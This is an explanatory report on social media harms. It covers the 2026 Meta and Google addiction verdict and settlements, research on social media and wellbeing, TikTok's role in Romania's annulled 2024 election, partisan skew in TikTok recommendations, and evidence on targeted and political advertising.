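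Anna Lembke, a Stanford psychiatrist who specializes in addiction, testified for Kaley that social media can be addictive in much the same way as a drug. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use". The main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses does not list social media addiction, so the term has no agreed clinical definition. The jury did not need one to decide whether the companies had been negligent.

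Meta pointed to Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube argued that it is a streaming service, not a social media site. Its lawyers said Kaley had watched Shorts for an average of only about a minute a day. Both companies said their platforms are safe for most young users, according to Scientific American.

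Kaley had to show that the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in her problems, and nine of the 12 jurors had to agree. She did not have to prove that the platforms were the only or main cause. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours, as Smith reports in *Legal expert calls verdict in social media addiction trial a promising development* (2026). At one point they told Judge Carolyn Kuhl that they were having difficulty with one of the two defendants, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

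The jury found both companies negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn users of the dangers. It awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also found that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and so awarded her another $3 million in punitive damages. Meta owed 70% of each sum, $4.2 million in total, and Google owed the remaining $1.8 million.

### Design, content and Section 230

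Kaley's lawyers sued over how the companies had built their services because a suit over the content of posts would probably have failed. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually shields websites from liability for what their users post, though the users themselves may still be liable. Kuhl let the case go to trial on the grounds that it concerned "product design and other non-speech issues", and the jurors had to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen.

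It is hard to say how far the verdict was about recommendation, because the jury judged each company's negligence as a whole and did not divide the blame between ranking, autoplay and notifications. Autoplay works the same way whatever the next video is, but a recommender chooses that video, so it is difficult to blame the recommender while ignoring what it chose.

Other courts have applied Section 230 differently. In the parallel federal litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and engagement-driven algorithms, but allowed claims over weak parental controls and filters that alter users' appearance. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia treated TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect.

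Some critics think the distinction between design and content is empty. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), imagines an Instagram with the same scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be hooked, so these features matter only because of the content they deliver. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the line "illusory" because arranging other people's posts is an editorial decision. Every search engine and forum has to put its material in some order, and Masnick warns that if any order can be a defective design, small sites will face lawsuits that only large companies can afford. Cautious sites might also remove lawful posts about subjects such as eating disorders, including posts by people who are recovering.

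The plaintiffs' side answers that a feature can contribute to an injury even if content does too. Kuhl reasoned similarly before the trial that a feature that drives someone to keep watching may itself be a cause of harm. The paint example doesn't refute this, because a feature that is harmless with some content can still add to the harm from other content.

The answer works better for some features than for others. A company can silence notifications at 2 a.m. without changing what anyone may post or read, but changing its ranking changes which lawful posts people see. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behaviour, which is closer to what Kaley's lawyers objected to.

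### Appeals and settlements

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). She refused in June. *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July. YouTube followed on 13 July. Meta argues that content posted by users was the main cause of Kaley's injuries. If the appeals court agrees, Section 230 could still protect the company.

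The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law. State investigators had posed as children and recorded the sexual solicitations they received, so the case was less about compulsive use than the Los Angeles one. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address harm to young people. The judge also ordered it to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day (ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*, 2026). Meta said it would appeal.

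A far larger settlement followed on 26 August, in the second week of a federal trial in Oakland. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion to Texas, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and individuals and schools can still sue. PBS's *Meta reaches 17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* reports that about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections.

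| Feature for users under 18 | What Meta agreed to |
| --- | --- |
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram, or one hour if other platforms agree to similar terms |
| Long sessions | Pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and again at 60 and 90 minutes |
| Night use | Blocked from midnight to 6 a.m., or from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. if other platforms agree |
| Notifications | Blocked by default at night and during school hours |
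| Likes and filters | No displayed like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters |
| Ranking | An optional feed without personalization |

Parents can lift the daily limit and the night block, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* describes the pauses. An independent auditor will check compliance. Most of these terms limit how long teenagers can use the apps, and only the optional feed changes how posts reach them. Teenagers who don't choose it will still get posts ranked by predicted engagement, though for fewer hours.

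A second Los Angeles test case ended without a verdict. The plaintiffs were K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., aged 16 (MyNewsLA's *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap*, 2026). They blamed social media for depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Meta settled with K.D.B. during jury selection, and Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). TikTok and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had also settled (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026). These deals are weak evidence of whether the platforms caused harm, because a company may pay to avoid the risk of losing even if it thinks it is right.

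### Paying people to leave

The companies told Kaley's jury there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental health problems. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that paid randomly chosen people to deactivate their accounts. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) studied American Facebook users willing to leave the site for four weeks for less than $102. Those paid to leave gained about an hour a day, spent more time with friends and family, and reported slightly greater well-being.

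A larger test was part of the Meta collaboration during the 2020 election. The treated groups left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the control groups left for only the first week. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports the effect on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety.

| Experiment | Participants | Time away | Improvement |
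| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook, 2018 | About 1,700 | Four weeks | 0.09 SD |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | Six weeks | 0.060 SD |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | Six weeks | 0.041 SD |

If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.06 SD would move a person from the middle of the population to feeling better than about 52% of it. An exploratory analysis found that the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25, a group that includes Kaley, while the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35.

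Participants knew whether they had left, and anyone who had read that social media is bad for people might have expected to feel better. Meta raised a similar objection to its own research. In a November 2025 federal court filing, school districts suing the company alleged that it had halted a 2020 study, Project Mercury, after people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The objection is reasonable, but expectations can't explain every result of this kind.

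In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared American colleges that already had Facebook with colleges still waiting for it during its staggered rollout between 2004 and 2006. They estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Facebook had no news feed until September 2006, so most of this harm cannot have come from a recommender. The researchers think it came from students comparing themselves unfavorably with their peers.

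Deactivating a social media account removes friends' messages and photos along with the ranking, so deactivation experiments cannot isolate the effect of recommendation. Gauthier and colleagues isolated the effect of X's feed ranking and found no measurable change in adults' life satisfaction after seven weeks.

### The dispute over teenagers

The participants in the deactivation experiments were adults, while most evidence about teenagers comes from surveys. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed answers from 355,358 adolescents. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match, which is slightly stronger than the association between well-being and eating potatoes regularly.

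The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt object that this average mixes television with social media and boys with girls. They and their colleagues reanalysed some of the same data in *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls* (2022), and found a correlation of about 0.2 between social media use and poor mental health among girls. That is large enough to matter for public health if social media is the cause, but unhappy girls may also turn to their phones more. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski followed 12,672 young people in Britain aged 10 to 15 for up to eight years, and found that social media use and life satisfaction each predicted small changes in the other, more often among girls.

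Experiments with younger people are fewer and smaller. In one Canadian study, 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25 were either limited to an hour of social media a day for three weeks or allowed to use it as usual. Those with the limit came to feel better about their appearance and weight. The result supports part of Kaley's account, since body image is a common complaint about Instagram, but it does not show what years of use do to a child.

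Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s. He thinks experiments on individuals understate the harm. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may lose touch with friends who stay, but if her whole class quit, they might start meeting in person again. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that studies like Orben's do not support his claim and that young people who already have problems often use social media more. The US National Academies of Sciences concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, but recognized that it could harm some of them.

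Haidt's point about groups is good and also applies to experiments on political feeds. It explains why a large effect could go undetected, but it is not evidence that such an effect exists. Test scores, family life and the economy also changed during the 2010s, so researchers cannot separate their effects from those of phones by timing alone.

### One person and the average

Kaley's jurors heard detailed evidence about her life and had to decide whether two companies' negligence had probably contributed to her problems. They could not observe how she would have fared without Instagram. Researchers can compare groups, but a difference between averages cannot identify which individuals social media harmed. Kaley could have been badly hurt even if most teenagers are fine, and a correct verdict about her would not show how many of the other plaintiffs have a good case.

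The average improvement of 0.041 SD among people who left Instagram could mean that everyone felt very slightly better, or that 4.1% of them improved by a full standard deviation, a large change, and nobody else changed. If some people felt worse without the app, the share who benefited could be larger.

The same small decline in everyone's mental health can leave many more people needing help. Suppose 10% of students score badly enough on a depression questionnaire to need help, and everyone's score then worsens by the 0.085 standard deviations that Braghieri and colleagues estimated. If scores follow a bell curve, the share above the threshold rises to about 11.6%, or 16,000 more students in every million.

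There is some direct evidence that social media affects teenagers differently. Beyens and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, asked 63 Dutch teenagers about their mood and social media use several times a day for a week. After browsing, 46% tended to feel better, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different. The sample was small, the effects were momentary, and the teenagers chose when to browse. A stronger test would switch ranking on and off at random for the same teenagers over many months and compare how each teenager fared with and without it.

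## TikTok and Romania's annulled 2024 election

In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after considering how online campaigning had affected voters. Investigators have since published much about the accounts and payments behind one candidate's rise on TikTok, but nobody has shown how many votes those accounts and payments won him.

### From the first round to the repeat election

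Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, had single-digit support in most polls before the first round on 24 November 2024. He declared no campaign spending, relied heavily on TikTok, and came first with 22.9% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a centre-right candidate, came second with 19.2%, only 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu.

The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later, President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, including 797 that dated from 2016 and had done little since. One TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. The services pointed to similarities with Russian operations in other countries, but the published documents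 did not prove that Russia had run this one.

On 6 December, with the run-off two days away and Romanians abroad already voting, the court annulled the whole election. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) reports that the judges were unanimous and relied partly on the declassified findings. The Romanian presidency now gives three grounds for the decision: non-transparent promotion on social media, unlabelled election advertising, and breaches of campaign finance rules. Elbers (2026) reports in *2024* that Iohannis's successor, Nicușor Dan, said in November 2026 that Russian interference was not the legal basis for the annulment. Hours later, Dan clarified that Moscow had still tried to manipulate the vote.

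The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on classified intelligence alone. Voters can't check secret evidence, and an annulment cancels votes they have already cast.

In March 2025 the electoral authorities barred Georgescu from the repeat election. George Simion, who leads the far-right party AUR, won the first round in May with 41%, and Dan beat him in the run-off with 53.6%. Simion and Georgescu had together won 36.8% in November 2024, so support for the far right did not collapse once the covert campaign became public. This suggests much of that support did not depend on fake accounts. But anger at the annulment may have won Simion votes, and people the campaign persuaded in 2024 may have stayed persuaded.

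### How fake interest reaches real viewers

A recommender uses early reactions to a video to decide who else might like it. People who control many accounts can supply some of those reactions themselves. In a hypothetical example, a platform shows each new video to 1,000 people, and to another 10,000 if it gets at least 50 responses. A video with 40 genuine responses would go no further, but 20 additional fake ones would get it shown to 10,000 more people, whether or not they have searched for the candidate or followed any of his supporters. If 4% of these viewers respond, the system can use their 400 genuine reactions to learn what sort of person to show the video to next.

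The number of fake accounts is therefore a poor measure of their effect. In the example, twenty fake responses produced 10,000 real views, but they would have added nothing if the video had already had 50 genuine responses, or if the platform had recognized the accounts as fake and ignored them.

Paid influencers don't need to fake reactions, because their followers watch them anyway, but they may hide the payment. A viewer who doesn't know about it takes the video for the influencer's own opinion, and the ranking software ranks it like any other popular video. A label would let viewers take the payment into account. It would also have let TikTok enforce its ban on paid political advertising.

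### The accounts and the money

In April 2025, TikTok published its own report on the election as a signatory of the EU's code of conduct on disinformation. It said it had removed six covert influence networks in 2024 that specifically targeted Romanians, according to Agerpres' *TikTok riscă amenzi de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026). It also reported a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that tried to promote AUR and Georgescu with mass comments. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) dates this activity to December 2024, after the first round. The network is close in size to the 25,000 accounts reported by the intelligence services, but TikTok's figure is not evidence of what those accounts did before 24 November.

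Romania's defence council complained that TikTok had not marked Georgescu as a political candidate, which let his videos escape restrictions that applied to his rivals. TikTok denied treating his account differently from other candidates' and pointed out that politicians had also campaigned on other platforms.

It is less clear who paid for the campaign. Russia denied any involvement. In March 2025, Romanian prosecutors detained a businessman on suspicion of paying TikTok users to promote Georgescu. In December 2024, the Romanian investigative site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, even though the party had its own candidate for president. The influencers described the qualities they wanted in a president without naming anyone, but many comments under their videos named Georgescu. The declassified documents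 had treated this influencer campaign as part of the effort to promote him and likened it to a Russian operation in Ukraine.

The party said it had paid for a campaign of its own and that someone had hijacked it. The agency it had hired said another firm had changed the campaign's hashtag without its approval. If so, the party paid for publicity that helped an opponent, and a payment record alone cannot show whom a campaign was meant to help. Snoop's report undermines one part of the case for Russian direction, but it doesn't explain the other payments or the networks of fake accounts.

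### Did the campaign change the result?

Georgescu finished about 350,600 votes ahead of Ciolacu, who came third. To put Georgescu in the run-off, the covert campaign would have needed to win him at least that many votes, a sixth of his total, if the people it won over would otherwise have stayed at home. If they would otherwise have divided evenly between Lasconi and Ciolacu, about 234,000 would have been enough. The contest for second place was so close that one voter in every 3,400 could have decided whether Lasconi or Ciolacu faced Georgescu, so even a campaign with a tiny effect could have changed who came second.

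No published evidence shows whether the effect was closer to 2,740 votes or 350,000. The experiments on Facebook and X tested whether feeds changed opinions that many participants had held for years. A little-known candidate has more to gain from exposure, because people can't vote for someone they have never heard of. However, many Romanians were also angry with the governing parties, and some would have found Georgescu without any help from fake accounts. To separate the effect of the fake accounts from the effect of that anger, researchers would need TikTok's records of who saw his videos, an estimate of how the feed would have ranked them without the fake reactions, and evidence of how those viewers voted.

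Two years after the annulment, Romania has no official report on it, according to Digi24's *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024 și niciun raport* (2026). Dan has suggested that there may never be a separate report, and has proposed a broader review of Russian influence over the past decade instead. AUR presented its own report in November 2026, which the presidency said "brings no new arguments to the legal debate" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment*). Adevărul's *Ziua care a despărţit România în tabere total opuse* (2026) notes that each camp has found its own arguments in the absence of convincing explanations based on clear evidence.

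The main criminal trial will probably not show whether anyone manipulated TikTok before the vote, and even a conviction would not prove that someone did. Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 other defendants went on trial in Bucharest on 9 September 2026, accused of actions against the constitutional order. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Georgescu and Potra of discussing, immediately after the annulment, a plan for people with military training to turn protests violent.

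### The European Commission's election case

On 5 December 2024, the day before the annulment, the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections in the EU. It opened formal proceedings on 17 December. According to *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (European Commission, 2024), the proceedings cover TikTok's recommender system, notably the risk that people will exploit it with coordinated or automated accounts, and the company's policy on political advertising and paid political content. The Commission is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited "serious indications" that foreign actors had used TikTok to interfere in Romania.

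As in the rabbit hole case, the Commission only has to decide whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risks. It could therefore find against TikTok even if the campaign won Georgescu very few votes, or clear the company even though covert accounts were active.

The election case was still open in autumn 2026. On 8 October, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Romanian journalists that the Commission was asking TikTok for considerable evidence and that other European elections were now adding to the investigation. The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November 2026, records five preliminary findings against TikTok since the election case opened, all in the older proceedings that include the rabbit hole case.

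The Act sets no deadline, and the Commission has finished other cases faster. It opened proceedings against the shopping platform Temu in October 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026. An election case may be harder because investigators have to reconstruct what a personalized feed showed users during a few weeks in the past. The delay still matters because Romania held its repeat election, and other EU countries held elections, before the Commission had said what TikTok should have done differently.

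### Partisan skew in the 2024 US election

The US presidential election took place the same month, and researchers measured TikTok's feed during the campaign. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki (2025) ran 323 audit experiments between 30 April and 11 November 2024. They gave hundreds of automated accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia an apparent political leaning by having them watch Democratic or Republican videos, then recorded what TikTok recommended. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos, which the researchers classified by politics and party.

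Accounts that had started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The pattern appeared in all three states and came mainly from videos attacking the other party. It remained after the researchers adjusted for likes, views, comments, shares and followers.

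The audit is stronger evidence about TikTok's feed than anything published on Romania, because the researchers treated the two kinds of account alike and compared what TikTok recommended to them. It is much weaker evidence of manipulation, because its design could not identify the cause of the difference it found. It also did not measure whether anyone's vote changed.

TikTok may also learn some political interests more readily than others, which would make two sets of test accounts harder to compare. If Republican training works better than Democratic training, for example, Republican accounts will get more matching videos even from a system that favors neither party. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a way to check whether training worked. After training 25 accounts on partisan channels, the researchers looked at about 60 recommendations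 per account to see whether the feed reflected the intended leaning. They retrained the accounts that failed and excluded any that failed again.

### How a feed can tilt without a campaign

A small difference in how well two parties' videos hold attention can become a larger difference in how often a feed recommends them, because the feed shows only the highest-scoring videos. Suppose both parties post the same number of videos, their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and a tenth of the Democratic videos score high enough to be recommended. If the average Republican video scores 0.2 standard deviations higher, the feed recommends 14% of Republican videos, or 40% more than it does Democratic ones, although a typical Republican video would score higher than only 58% of Democratic videos. An advantage of about 0.065 standard deviations would be enough to produce the 11.8% gap in the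 audit.

Such an advantage can have ordinary causes. One party may have more skilled video makers, or a candidate people find more entertaining. Donald Trump's TikTok account has 14.6 million followers and Kamala Harris's has 9.3 million, according to the audit of comment sections. Opponents can also add to the advantage. If many Democrats watch Republican attack videos to the end out of anger or curiosity, the system learns to recommend those videos to similar accounts. Replies had a similar effect on X, where Democrats' feeds clashed most with their stated values.

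Kaufman and colleagues adjusted for likes and views, which makes simple popularity a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude all of these causes. Public counts add up everyone's reactions, while TikTok predicts how long a particular viewer will watch, using data that outsiders can't see. Without that data, nobody outside the company can rule out a deliberate preference. TikTok could test for one by ranking the same videos again with each suspected factor removed. That test could also show how much of Georgescu's reach in Romania would have remained without the fake accounts.

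## Targeted advertising: psychological profiles, political messages and scams

Advertisers can pay to appear in a feed rather than use fake accounts to manipulate it, and the platform will look for the people most likely to respond. Critics fear that political campaigns use this service to exploit voters' personalities and that scammers use it to find victims. Experiments on political ads have mostly found small effects. The evidence on scams, which comes largely from internal Meta documents, suggests a more serious problem.

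### How an ad finds its audience

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram first decides who may see an ad, choosing by age, gender, location, interests and behaviour, according to the advertising trainer Jon Loomer. Advertisers can also upload a list of customers or have Meta recognize people who have visited their website. Meta calls these groups custom audiences. From such a group it can build a lookalike audience of other users whom its software estimates to be similar. The advertiser doesn't need to know what the people on the list have in common. A swindler who uploads a list of past victims may therefore reach people who resemble them, just as a charity may reach other generous people by uploading a list of its donors.

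Everyone in the chosen audience could see the ad, but an automated auction decides who does. The marketing agency Power Digital gives the formula as

total value = bid × estimated action rate + relevance and quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a particular person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click or buy. Quality depends partly on how people react to the ad, for example by hiding it (Marin Software, *How to Structure for Scale on Facebook*). The ad with the highest total value wins. An ad that is more likely to get a response can therefore beat one with a higher bid (The Keyword, *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*).

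In an invented example, a bank bids $20 for each new savings customer, and a fake trading scheme bids $8 for each person who signs up. The bank's ad gets a 1-cent bonus for quality, and the scheme's ad gets a 2-cent penalty because some people have hidden it.

| Viewer | Bank's ad | Trading scheme's ad | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical user | $20 × 0.2% + $0.01 = $0.05 | $8 × 0.1% − $0.02 = −$0.012 | Bank |
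| User who often clicks on offers of quick profits | $20 × 0.2% + $0.01 = $0.05 | $8 × 1.5% − $0.02 = $0.10 | Trading scheme |

The scheme bids less than half as much as the bank, but it wins the auction for the second user because the software predicts that he is 15 times as likely as a typical user to sign up. The formula treats the chance of a response the same whether it comes from a sound interest in investing or a weakness for get-rich-quick offers, so the system can target gullible people without anyone instructing it to.

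### Cambridge Analytica

Much of the fear about political targeting goes back to Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. It obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users through a third-party app, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). Roughly 300,000 people took a personality quiz on the app, which belonged to Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University. Facebook's rules at the time let apps collect data about their users' friends, so each quiz-taker exposed nearly 300 other people on average.

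Kogan compared people's quiz results with the Facebook pages they had liked, and used the patterns to estimate the personalities of their friends who had never seen the quiz. The US Securities and Exchange Commission said in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had paid him to create personality scores for about 30 million Americans.

Alexander Nix, the firm's chief executive, told a New York audience in 2016 that the firm had four or five thousand pieces of data on every American adult and could fit messages to their personalities. To promote gun rights, for example, it would show anxious people a burglary, and show people who cared about tradition a father and son out hunting.

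Britain's Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, found much less than this. She reported in 2020 that the firm had mainly used well-known methods and widely available technology. Internal messages showed that some of its staff doubted the accuracy of the work. She also found that the firm had taken no part in the Brexit referendum campaign beyond some early inquiries involving the UK Independence Party.

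Cambridge Analytica executives admitted to the New York Times in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles for Trump. Ted Cruz's campaign for the Republican nomination had tried the firm's models earlier, and a former aide called them unreliable. In one early test, more than half of the Oklahoma voters the firm had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate. Aleksandr Kogan, who supplied the firm with personality predictions based on Facebook data, said they were six times more likely to get all five of a person's traits wrong than to get all five right. He had an interest in playing down the affair, but a model that inaccurate would be of little use for choosing messages.

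Cambridge Analytica may still have helped with more ordinary targeting. Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that the firm had helped build a 2016 Trump campaign database that put 3.5 million Black Americans in a category called "Deterrence". The label suggests that the campaign hoped they wouldn't vote, but it doesn't show which ads they saw or whether any of them decided not to vote.

The legal penalties concern privacy rather than persuasion. The US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019. On 21 October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay the state another $25 billion after a jury found 26 of the company's statements misleading, including statements about who could access users' data. Meta says that it will appeal and that the state did not prove any consumer was misled.

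### Ads matched to personality

Psychological targeting could still work, even though Cambridge Analytica failed to deliver it. Matz, Kosinski, Nave and Stillwell (2017) tested it in *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*. They used Facebook likes to find audiences that were probably high or low in a trait, then ran ads designed for each.

The largest of the three field tests reached about 3.1 million women in Britain with ads for a beauty retailer. The ad for extraverts showed a lively social scene, and the one for introverts showed a quiet one. The researchers showed both ads to both audiences. Women who saw the ad designed for their audience were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw the other ad. In a test with a crossword app, matching ads to people's openness to experience raised clicks by 38% and installations by 31%.

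The beauty campaign produced only 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women reached. If the matched and mismatched ads reached equal numbers, matching added roughly 80 purchases among 1.6 million women. A gain of that size may be valuable to a retailer, but it falls far short of control over a population.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that even this gain might not have come from matching. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook's delivery system, which is designed to show ads to people likely to respond, selected which members of each audience saw which ad. The women who saw the matched ad may therefore already have differed from those who saw the other ad.

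An invented example shows how serious this could be. Half of an audience are keen shoppers, who buy after 0.02% of ads, and the other half buy after 0.01%, whichever ad they see. If the system shows the matched ad to three keen shoppers for every other person, and the mismatched ad in the reverse ratio, the purchase rates are 0.0175% for the matched ad and 0.0125% for the mismatched one. Matching then appears to raise the purchase rate by 40%, although it has no effect.

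Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, since matching seemed to help with several ads and two traits. But settling the question would require a different design, in which researchers assign people to ads at random before the auction and compare the groups as assigned.

### Political ads and close elections

Political ads have been tested more fairly than personality matching. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. They randomly assigned people to watch campaign ads or an unrelated ad. A campaign ad moved opinions of the candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish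 from no effect.

The researchers also checked whether the ads had large effects in some settings despite the small average, and they didn't seem to. Attack ads and positive ads had similarly small effects, as did ads shown early or late, in swing states or elsewhere, and to Democrats, Republicans or independents. These results make it unlikely that any type of ad works very well on one large group.

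An effect of 0.7 points could still matter in a close race. If a million people saw an ad and the effect lasted until election day, the candidate would gain 7,000 votes. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. But the surveys questioned people soon after they watched an ad, and by election day they may have forgotten it or seen several ads from the other side.

In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) estimated how much microtargeting adds to persuasion. They tested messages about a policy on one group of people, then trained software to predict which message would work best on whom. In new survey experiments, choosing messages this way was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives, which included showing everyone the message that had done best overall.

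The advantage appeared mainly for one of the two policies tested. Using more than one personal trait to choose the message did not increase the advantage, which counts against Nix's claim that thousands of pieces of data were the key. A campaign could get most of the available benefit from one basic trait, such as a voter's party.

These experiments measured opinions on policies, which are probably easier to change than votes for president. If the 70% advantage carried over to votes, it would raise Coppock and colleagues' 0.7 points to about 1.2, and the 7,000 votes to 12,000. That would be just enough to reverse the result in Georgia, provided the opposing campaign did nothing similar.

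Both studies showed people particular messages in a survey. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) instead tested all the ads that campaigns ran on the two platforms. As part of the Meta collaboration in 2020, researchers replaced all political ads with other ads for a random group of users in the six weeks before the election. The experiment included 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Among Facebook participants whose ads were not replaced, the average person saw 23 political ads a week, and the 1% who saw the most saw at least 175.

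For another group of Facebook users, the experiment removed only the political ads targeted using customer lists, website visits or lookalike audiences. Such ads made up 62% of the political ads in the control group's feeds, and those using lookalike audiences accounted for 20%.

Neither change had a detectable effect on what people knew, how polarized they were, how they saw the candidates, whether they voted or whom they voted for. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations on affective polarization and 0.024 on opinions of Trump.

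The effects were small partly because campaigns mostly used targeting to reach their own supporters. About 46% of presidential ads asked for donations, while 26% tried to persuade. Undecided voters saw fewer political ads than people who had made up their minds. In this election, at least, campaigns rarely used the system to find wavering voters and exploit their weaknesses.

The experiment's null results don't rule out an effect large enough to decide a close election. Allcott and colleagues estimate that seeing the ads gained a party 0.020 net votes per supporter, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.042. A person who votes instead of staying at home adds one net vote, and a person who switches sides adds two. If a million of a party's supporters in one state saw its ads and the other party ran none, the party would gain about 20,000 votes. The confidence interval runs from a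 loss of 2,000 to a gain of 42,000, so Facebook ads could in principle have decided Georgia. In practice both parties advertise, so much of the gain would cancel out.

Removing only the targeted ads seemed to help Trump, by 0.027 net votes per person. This could mean that the ads had worked, since most of the partisan presidential ads that participants saw were Democratic. The researchers think the result was probably due to chance. It was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests, removing all political ads had no such effect, and the effect did not come mainly from the people who would have seen the most ads.

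The last six weeks of a presidential race may also be the worst time to look for persuasion. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied a longer campaign, in which a progressive group spent $8.9 million over eight months of 2020 showing anti-Trump ads to voters it considered persuadable in five swing states. The ads had no detectable effect on overall turnout. They raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and lowered it by about 0.3 among people who leaned towards Trump, though the second estimate could easily be due to chance. Differences of this size matter in a state decided by a quarter of a point, but would go unnoticed in most elections.

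### Europe's rules on political ads

The European Union now regulates political ads much more strictly than the evidence of their effect on votes alone would seem to require. Its regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising took full effect on 10 October 2025. Each ad must carry a label that identifies the sponsor, the election or law it concerns, how much the sponsor paid and whether the ad was targeted. Online advertisers may use personal data to target people only if those people supplied the data themselves and explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. The rules ban profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political ads in the three months before a vote.

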